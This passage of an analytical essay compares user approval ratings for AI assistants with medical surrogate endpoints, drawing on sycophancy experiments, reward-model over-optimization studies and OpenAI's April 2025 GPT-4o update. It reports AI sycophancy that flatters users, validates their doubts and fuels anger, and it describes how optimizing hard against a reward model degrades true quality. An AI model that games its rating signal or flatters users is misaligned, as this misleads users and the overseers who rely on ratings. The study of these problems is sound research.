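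The study bears on Prentice's third condition, that the surrogate is informative about the outcome. A thumbs up was informative, but in the wrong direction, since conversations that received one were slightly more likely to be potentially distorting. Potential distortion is not quite the same as harm, and a person who asks for help wording a difficult message may have good reason to be grateful. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant. The study cannot show how a change to Claude would affect ratings or distortion.

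Average ratings would be a poor way to detect the worst conversations, because these are rare. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of ordinary conversations. If users rated these conversations as often as any others, and every rating changed from thumbs up to thumbs down, the overall share of thumbs up would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Advice that takes the user's side

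Randomized experiments on sycophancy give clearer evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three of them with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The AI endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the other half had done. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales:

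| Question | Difference with the endorsing AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

Participants gave higher ratings to the AI that left them less willing to make amends, and said they were more likely to return to it. Some of them may have been in the right, in which case their reluctance to apologize did no harm. The other two experiments avoided this problem by having 1,605 people imagine themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be wrong. Reading a reply that took their side reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points in one experiment and 1.04 in the other,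 and they again rated that reply higher.

The live experiment can also be used to check Prentice's fourth condition, with participants' belief that they were right as the outcome. The condition requires the rise in ratings to account for the whole rise in that belief. The confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.4 points for ratings and 1.6 for the belief. Assuming a straight-line relationship, a 0.46-point rise in ratings could account for a rise of only about 0.5 points in the belief, even if the two were perfectly correlated. The belief rose by twice that, so the AI must have influenced people in ways that their ratings did not capture.

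The measured harm of sycophancy depends on what the sycophantic AI is compared with. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a disapproving AI rather than a neutral one, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving AI, which could have persuaded people to apologize when they would not otherwise have considered it.

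Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that the harm from sycophantic AI is smaller when it is compared with neutral advice, though it does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who measured other outcomes.

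In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People found the sycophantic AI more helpful and felt better after talking to it, but they finished slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had labeled the satisfaction measure exploratory in advance. They found no significant difference in time spent with others, in how well people felt others understood them, or in intellectual humility. Any harm from the AI that people rated more helpful was modest and appeared in only some of the measures.

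There is also evidence that people can benefit from sycophantic advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether such advice pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Across 30 settings and 1,500 participants, it instead narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people, on average, allow for the flattery and still learn from the information. Less sycophantic advice might have narrowed the gap further, but the result is a reason not to assume that sycophantic advice is worse than no advice.

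A change can also affect approval without changing the AI's influence. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of the replies. Participants rated the reply 0.64 points higher in quality when told a person had written it, but the reply had no more influence on their judgment. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a dispute with a sycophantic AI, some of them under a banner warning about sycophancy. The warnings changed how people saw the chatbot, but not its effect on how right they felt or whether they meant to make amends. A company that removed such a banner could see its ratings improve while its assistant influenced people as much as before.

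### A warm personality over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a language model's warmth by adjusting its internal activity. The five versions ranged from a cold, formal one to one that expressed feelings and sought a relationship with the user. In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the UK each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

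On average, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. The gap in engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more.

The extra approval brought no measurable benefit. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health between people with the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a small average effect over that period, but not serious harm to a few vulnerable people or effects that take longer to appear.

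Retention might have looked even better. People given the warm versions felt 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended and were 5.8 points more interested in future AI companionship. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. This estimate lacks strong statistical support, but it illustrates how people can return to an AI without being satisfied with it.

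The trial also contains some of the best evidence in favor of ratings. The researchers asked people how helpful each conversation was, as well as how likeable and engaging. People rated warm and cold versions as almost equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points, −1.9 to 2.3), and health did not differ between the versions either. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or government policy. Those who discussed personal matters liked the AI slightly more but found it 4.3 points less helpful, and their emotional health was slightly worse at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations, 0.01 to 0.11). Whether the AI could remember earlier conversations made no difference to helpfulness ratings or to health. Helpfulness ratings therefore matched the health results in all three comparisons, whereas likeability ratings matched them only for memory.

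Three comparisons within one trial are not much evidence, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that sycophancy did raise ratings of helpfulness. This may be because people can tell a friendly tone from a useful answer but have more trouble telling agreement from good advice. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues varied tone and agreement separately, agreement raised the rated quality of a reply, while a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect.

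Ratings can also change because people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. How useful the AI seemed and how close people felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A company that compared this month's ratings with last month's could mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of an update, which is one reason to run an A/B test.

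### Ratings after the consequences

People may judge advice better once they have acted on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice. The AI had also given the control group suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

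The researchers then asked whether the advice had made people feel better, and the two groups gave similar answers. Their wellbeing was also similar, with a difference of −0.02 on a combined score (−0.07 to 0.04). Participants randomly given a version of the AI that knew their personal details valued the advice slightly more if they followed it, and their wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher (by 0.05, 0.01 to 0.08). In both comparisons, delayed ratings therefore agreed with wellbeing about which conversations had helped more. But people reported both at the same time, so if one group happened to contain more cheerful people, that group would have scored higher on both.

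Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies (by 0.09), but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. An A/B test that measured only mood at the end of a conversation would have favored small talk about hobbies over advice on personal issues, even though the advice turned out to be no worse for people.

As in CAST, comparing individuals could mislead. People who followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and their wellbeing improved more. The same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

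The control group also talked to an AI, so the trial does not show that AI advice is useless. Other AI products appear to affect wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial of the Flourish app, reports that the app helped students maintain positive moods.

Liang and colleagues tested the timing of feedback more directly in 2025, using a simulated online shop. People chose a product with an AI's help and rated the AI, then rated it again after learning whether the product had the features they wanted. When the researchers had trained the AI on immediate ratings, people's satisfaction fell once they knew what they had bought. Satisfaction held up much better when the training had used ratings given after a simulated outcome. Purchases suit delayed ratings, though, because the buyer soon finds out whether the AI was right.

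### AI tutors and what students learned

Exam scores are a more objective outcome because they don't depend on how students feel about the AI. In a trial that Bastani and colleagues published in *PNAS* in 2025, nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, a version that gave hints designed with teachers, or only their usual materials. All of them then took an exam without AI.

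| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the problem. The practice scores wrongly made both chatbots look much better than no AI, but they correctly ranked the chatbot that gave hints above the ordinary one. A measure can therefore help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant and still be a bad guide to whether students should use either.

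In other trials, people liked an AI and also benefited from it. Kestin and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that 194 physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. The students also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, which followed established teaching methods and did not simply give answers. The tests came soon after each lesson, so they did not measure what students remembered months later.

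Also in 2025, Heinz and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* a trial of a therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell more among people who used it for four weeks than among people on a waiting list, and users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. The trial shows that a chatbot that users rate highly can help them, but not whether ratings would identify the better of two chatbots, because people on the waiting list had no chatbot to rate.

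### Which outcomes approval tracks

These trials differ too much for a fitted line, but the direction of each effect can be compared:

| Change | Approval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI endorses the user instead of disapproving (Cheng and colleagues) | Higher | Less willingness to repair a conflict |
| AI is sycophantic instead of neutral (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Higher | Slightly less satisfaction with social life |
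| AI is warm instead of cold (Kirk and colleagues) | More likeable, equally helpful | No difference in health, more attachment |
| Conversations are personal instead of political (Kirk and colleagues) | More likeable, less helpful | Slightly worse emotional health |
| AI knows personal details (Luettgau and colleagues) | Advice valued slightly more if followed | Slightly better wellbeing |
| Ordinary chatbot instead of no AI (Bastani and colleagues) | Students noticed no loss | Lower exam scores |
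| AI tutor instead of a class (Kestin and colleagues) | More engaged | More learning |

Approval seems to track benefits best when people know what they received, as with a purchase or advice they have already tried. Approval ratings did not reveal that a warm AI personality had no health benefit, or that people learned less mathematics. Higher approval went with worse outcomes most clearly when the AI judged the user's own conduct. In the one trial that compared the two questions, asking people whether an answer was helpful worked better than asking whether they liked the AI.

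Ratings were wrong in about half the table's rows, but that is not a fair estimate of how often they are wrong overall, because researchers chose most of these changes expecting trouble. The table includes no routine updates, such as those that fix errors in code or make answers more accurate. Ratings are probably more reliable for those updates, because users often notice when an answer fails. Trials that measured both ratings and outcomes for routine updates would test this, but companies have had little reason to publish them.

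All of these outcomes concern the user, and most are self-reported. None of the studies measures alignment as a whole, which also depends on whether an AI follows its developer's rules and how it behaves when nobody is rating it.

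## What happens when the measure becomes the target

The experiments with sycophantic and warm assistants each compared a few versions that researchers had designed. Training on user ratings instead searches through a vast number of small changes for those that raise ratings most. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, it is too strong, since doctors have treated blood pressure as a target for decades with good results. The important question is how far someone can push a measure before the outcome stops improving. Medical researchers have tested this in large trials that targeted the same marker moderately in one group of patients and intensively in another.

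### Higher hemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Many kidney patients therefore have anemia, a shortage of hemoglobin, the protein in those cells that carries oxygen. Epoetin, a manufactured form of the hormone, has been on the US market since 1989 and reduces the need for blood transfusions. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA first approved a target of 10 to 11 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter of blood (g/dL) and raised the upper limit to 12 in 1994. Healthy adults usually have 12 to 17 g/dL.

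Many doctors expected a near-normal level to be better still. In observational studies, according to *Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events*, patients below 11 g/dL had a 20 to 70% higher risk of death than patients at about 11. Patients above 12 went into hospital less often, although they did not live longer. Three large trials then compared higher and lower targets. Their results appear in the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Epogen, a brand of epoetin:

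| Trial | Patients | Target, higher and lower (g/dL) | Median level reached | Main harm with the higher target (hazard ratio, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Hematocrit Study, 1993–1996 | 1,265 on dialysis, with heart disease | 14.0 and 10.0 | 12.6 and 10.3 | Death: 1.27 (1.04 to 1.54) |
| CHOIR, 2003–2006 | 1,432 not on dialysis | 13.5 and 11.3 | 13.0 and 11.4 | Death: 1.48 (0.97 to 2.27) |
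| TREAT, 2004–2009 | 4,038 with diabetes, not on dialysis | 13.0 and at least 9.0 | 12.5 and 10.6 | Stroke: 1.92 (1.38 to 2.68) |

Fleming cited the Normal Hematocrit Study, a dialysis trial, as an example of a reversed effect. Its first published report did not rule out that the higher hematocrit target made no difference, but the FDA's later figures show a statistically significant excess of deaths. With the higher target, 35% of patients died, compared with 29% with the lower one, or about one extra death for every 17 patients.

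In CHOIR, patients with the higher hemoglobin target received 11,215 units of epoetin a week, compared with 6,276 for those with the lower target. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports that 125 of 715 patients with the higher target died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 97 of 717 with the lower target. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups. TREAT compared a related drug, darbepoetin, with a placebo, and patients in the placebo group received darbepoetin if their hemoglobin fell below 9. Deaths and cardiovascular events together were about equally common in both groups (hazard ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.17), but 2.1% of patients a year had a stroke on darbepoetin, compared with 1.1% on placebo. A pooled analysis of nine trials found a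 17% higher risk of death with higher targets (confidence interval 1% to 35%).

The observational studies probably linked high hemoglobin to better outcomes because healthier patients reach a high level easily, while others would need a large and dangerous dose. The FDA warns that patients who respond poorly may be at even greater risk, and advises doctors not to keep raising the dose if 12 weeks of increases have not worked. The trials cannot show whether the extra red cells or the extra drug caused the harm, because patients given the higher target had both.

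Doctors accept moderate treatment because it spares patients transfusions, not because it has been shown to save lives. The FDA states that no trial has found a target or dose that avoids the added risks. It now recommends the lowest dose that reduces the need for transfusions, and tells doctors to cut or interrupt treatment when a dialysis patient's haemoglobin approaches 11 g/dL. In Britain, the target fell to 10–12 g/dL after these trials, according to *Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13*.

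### Intensive blood sugar control

Diabetes specialists had a similar hope for blood sugar. They track it with hemoglobin A1c, the percentage of hemoglobin that has sugar attached. Hoogwerf (2008), in *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, explains that the risk of heart disease rises steadily with A1c, even below the level at which doctors diagnose diabetes. A British trial brought A1c down to 7.0% in one group, compared with 7.9% under ordinary treatment. The group with lower A1c had less damage to small blood vessels and 16% fewer heart attacks, though the difference in heart attacks just missed statistical significance. According to *The glucose triad and its role in comprehensive glycaemic control*, specialists accepted until the late 2000s that A1c should be as low as a patient could realistically get it.

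Gerstein, Miller and colleagues tested this view in the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (2008). They enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Half, the intensive group, had a target A1c below 6.0%, and the other half, the standard group, had a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. Within a year, the median A1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and to 7.5% in the standard group, and both medians stayed at those levels.

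After a median of 3.4 years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or about one extra death for every 95 people. The investigators ended the intensive treatment early, in February 2008. But the intensive group had fewer nonfatal heart attacks, 186 compared with 235, so a trial that counted only those would have looked like a clear success.

A second large trial, ADVANCE, reached the same A1c without extra deaths. The figures below come from Hoogwerf and from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*:

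| | ACCORD | ADVANCE |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,251 | 11,140 |
| Median A1c at the start | 8.1% | 7.2% |
| Target with intensive treatment | Below 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Median A1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% |
| People with severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% |
| Deaths with intensive treatment | 22% more | 7% fewer, which could be chance |

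So an A1c of 6.4% is not deadly in itself. Patients in ACCORD started with a higher A1c, and doctors had to treat them more aggressively to reach that level. These patients also had severe low blood sugar far more often. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* connects the deaths with those episodes. But NEJM Journal Watch notes that low blood sugar could explain only a few of the deaths, and Hoogwerf, who worked on the trial, found no single drug or other cause that accounted for them. The two trials also differed in their patients and drugs, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

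A later analysis of ACCORD makes it more plausible that pushing treatment too hard caused the harm. Riddle and colleagues reported in *Diabetes Care* in 2010 that intensive treatment carried an excess risk of death only among people whose average A1c stayed above 7% despite treatment. People whose A1c came down as planned did not die more often than comparable people in the standard group. This comparison was not randomized, and people who respond well to treatment may be healthier to begin with. Still, as in the warning about epoetin, the danger seems greatest when doctors keep adding treatment and the marker barely moves.

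Similarly, while an AI assistant still makes many mistakes, correcting them may be the easiest way for its developer to raise its ratings. Once the remaining mistakes are hard to fix or hard for users to see, flattering users may be easier.

### The over-optimization curve

AI researchers have measured how a true score changes as they select more strongly for a stand-in. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known experiments, which are on reward models. Developers train these programs to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

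Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models. They then selected responses that a small model scored highly and scored them with the large model. In these experiments, the small model's score is the surrogate and the large model's score is treated as the truth.

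The simplest way to select is best-of-n. A language model generates n answers to a prompt, and researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger selection. Researchers measure how far selection moves the system from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer that selection produces, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after selection to its probability before, and then average these logarithms.

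For best-of-n, the result depends only on n. Let u be an answer's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u by n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues work with the square root of this quantity, d. They found that the true score R, measured from the starting model's average, follows

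R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the rate at which the true score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| Answers to choose from | d | True score | Score if the early trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
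| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| About 10^44 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Nobody could run the tests in the last two rows. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. But β is larger for smaller reward models, so the true score can start to decline at a number of answers that is feasible to test. With β = 0.25, it would peak at about 150 answers.

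Developers more often use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself over many rounds. The true score then follows a different curve, d(α − β log d), and the model has to move much further from its starting point for the same gain. The same value of d therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. Ouyang and colleagues had included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, such a penalty worked like stopping training earlier and did not improve the true score at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on the settings.

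### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does, and that both are normally distributed. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because error accounts for the other point. True quality still rises with the model's score, at half the rate, so this kind of error cannot make the true score fall.

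Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to favor length. Strong selection then produces extremely long answers, for which that pattern no longer holds. Doctors took a similar risk when they estimated the benefits of an A1c below 6% partly from data on people whose A1c was low without intensive treatment.

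A developer can reduce the problem by repeatedly collecting judgments of the new answers and retraining the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd·log k to the final score. Retraining does not recover the part of the gain lost to random error.

The experiments leave out a second gap, as the paper acknowledges. The large reward model stands in for people's judgments, which may themselves differ from what people want or need. For user ratings, the curve shows when a prediction of ratings stops being a good guide to ratings, but not when ratings stop being a good guide to users' interests, which could happen earlier. Fresh ratings would not help with this, because people who like flattery will still like it in the next round.

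### Later studies of over-optimization

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization in these methods too, using GPT-4 to judge which answers were better. The curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but another curve with a peak fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

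Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. They proved that, in a simplified model, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in quality between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the limit rises in proportion to d. Beyond that point, moving further from the starting model cannot help, and only more data can raise the limit. It does so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37% if p is 1, and by 84% if p is 0.01.

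Aouad and colleagues tested this with a judge of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of Gao and colleagues' judge. The smaller reward models chose among up to 8,192 answers, and they recorded the best true score at any number of answers. As predicted, this peak grew roughly with the square root of log M, including when they added random errors to the judge's choices. For the smallest reward model, growth in proportion to log M fitted nearly as well.

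The proof gives an upper bound but does not explain why the score falls once selection goes too far. Aouad and colleagues also leave human preferences and actual training of the language model for future work, so all three studies rely on an AI judge. The studies make it likely that a developer who optimizes a fixed reward model hard enough will run into problems, but they can't show at what point a company's own users would start to be worse off.

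### Anthropic's preference model on 360 prompts

Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations with Claude got a higher share of thumbs up. They also tested a reward model of the kind that Anthropic uses in training, which they call a preference model, to see whether choosing answers that it scores highly would make answers more "disempowering", for instance by giving a verdict on a question of values that the user might better settle alone.

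The researchers first had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce them. Another Claude model wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, then selected the highest-scoring answer from sets of up to 32. The Claude model that had written the conversations labeled which answers were disempowering. For comparison, they added one selector that always avoided disempowering answers when it could and another that always chose them.

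Stronger selection by the preference model barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic had not trained the preference model simply to predict thumbs. But a developer who relied on this model would get little protection against such answers. On the over-optimization curve, α is about zero for an outcome that selection initially neither helps nor harms.

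The test was also mild, because choosing among 32 answers corresponds to a d of only 1.6, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further. Sharma and colleagues add that their judge sometimes classified near-identical answers differently, so the real effect may be smaller than they measured. They designed the prompts to provoke disempowering answers, so the result does not show how often such answers would occur in ordinary use.

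### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a company gives ratings more weight in a product people already use. OpenAI described the update in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer account on May 2, 2025.

At the time, OpenAI trained each update with a mixture of rewards, including rewards for answers that were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, among them better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had seemed beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

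The problem was more the weight given to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data than the data itself, which OpenAI still described as often useful. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The other changes may have contributed, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

Before launch, the update went through four kinds of checks:

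- **Offline tests** of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** focused mostly on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.
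- **A/B tests** suggested that the small number of users who tried the model liked it.

OpenAI's testers had unfavorable impressions of an update that had scored well on its metrics. The company launched it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because OpenAI had just added thumbs data to the training, and thumbs were also among the measures in the test. An update trained to win more thumbs up should win more of them, whether through better answers or flattery. Similarly, a higher hemoglobin level shows that epoetin has worked on the bone marrow, but not that the patient is safer.

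The launch began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

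### How the episode compares with CAST

The update resembles the use of encainide and flecainide in several ways, but the evidence of harm is very different:

| | Drugs in CAST | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Measure that improved | Number of extra heartbeats | Users' reactions in A/B tests |
| Reason to trust it | People with many extra beats died more often | A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong |
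| Early doubts | Older trials had shown no survival benefit | Some testers felt that the model was off |
| People exposed | More than 200,000 Americans | Up to 500 million weekly users |
| How the problem came to light | Deaths in a randomized comparison | Early use, user feedback and internal monitoring |
| Harm counted in a controlled comparison | 2.5 times as many deaths as on placebo | None reported |
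| Time to reversal | Years after doctors began prescribing the drugs | Four days after the launch began |

In both cases, experts had reasons for doubt, but a favorable measure outweighed their doubts. The doubts about the drugs led to a trial, while OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

CAST established that the drugs killed people and roughly how many. OpenAI's account establishes that the model behaved in a way the company had meant to prevent. It contains no count of people who quarreled with their families, stopped a treatment or made a bad decision because of the update, and no comparison with users who kept the old version. The update may have done serious harm to some people, very little to most, or both. The account is good evidence that a model can get favorable ratings while clearly failing at alignment, in the sense of following its developer's own principles, but it provides little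 evidence about how much such a failure harms users.

The quick reversal was possible because people could see the fault in the answers themselves. A user could recognize extravagant praise for a bad idea without a control group, but a doctor whose patient died suddenly after a heart attack couldn't tell from that death whether a drug had caused it. Software is also easier to withdraw than a drug, since a company can replace a model on its own servers for everyone at once.

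The mechanisms differ as well. The CAST drugs probably killed patients through an effect on the heart separate from the suppression of extra beats. In the GPT-4o update, the flattery that raised user ratings also did whatever harm there was, so optimizing harder for ratings would be expected to produce more flattery and more harm. The hemoglobin trials are a closer parallel in one respect, because there too people pushed a useful treatment further than the evidence supported.

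### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model rested only on judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, the company had said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

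OpenAI has done at least some of this. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes sycophancy scores. The company also reported an early online comparison in which sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. This improved on the April test because it measured the behavior itself and not only whether people liked it. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the assistant to its standard safety tests for new models.

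Users' preferences still influence what companies offer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many people complained about losing the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that human feedback was still central to training, although developers now combine it with examples generated from written principles.

It is harder to judge from outside whether OpenAI would now hold back an update over its testers' doubts even if users liked it, because companies seldom announce the updates they decide not to launch.

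## Using an unproven measure and testing it later

Validating a surrogate can take longer than patients can wait. US law therefore lets the FDA approve some drugs based on an unvalidated surrogate, provided the company later checks the outcome itself. An AI company could likewise rely on user ratings for now while it collects evidence on whether they are a reliable measure of alignment.

### Three grades of surrogate

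The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* sorts surrogate endpoints into three grades. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit, as lowering blood pressure predicts fewer strokes. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but too little clinical data to count as validated. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. Companies can use a validated surrogate to seek ordinary approval, but a reasonably likely one supports only accelerated approval, which is for serious diseases.

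How a surrogate moves up a grade is less clear. The Duke Clinical Research Institute brief contrasts two examples. Treatment effects on the decline in kidney filtration are very strongly associated with effects on kidney failure, yet the FDA accepts this measure only in certain settings. Cancer researchers widely use progression-free survival, even though it is often only weakly associated with overall survival.

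### Accelerated approval and late confirmation

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, report that the agency used it 278 times up to 2021. Half of these approvals became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Many of the confirmatory trials for the other half were still running, so not all of those approvals were failures.

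In 2022, federal inspectors found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were past their original completion dates. Precision Medicine Online's *With new authorities FDA continuing to balance access uncertainty in accelerated approval* gives an average delay of 20 months for 104 such drugs, though that figure may cover only the late ones. Eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, is an extreme case. The FDA approved it in 2016 because it raised levels of the muscle protein dystrophin. Those levels were still less than 1% of normal, and key FDA staff thought at least 10% would be needed to predict a benefit. By April 2026, the drug's maker had still not produced the confirmatory data.

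Full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer or better. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 based on progression-free survival and later won full approval. A third of them had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life.

In late 2022, Congress gave the FDA more power to enforce the requirement for confirmatory trials. The agency can now require that a trial be under way before approval, set enrollment targets and withdraw a drug faster. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance, explains that a trial generally counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has started enrolling patients, and has made enough progress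 to suggest that it will finish on time. The FDA may make exceptions, for example for very rare diseases. An earlier, broader draft guidance rules out accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. That draft had not become final by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

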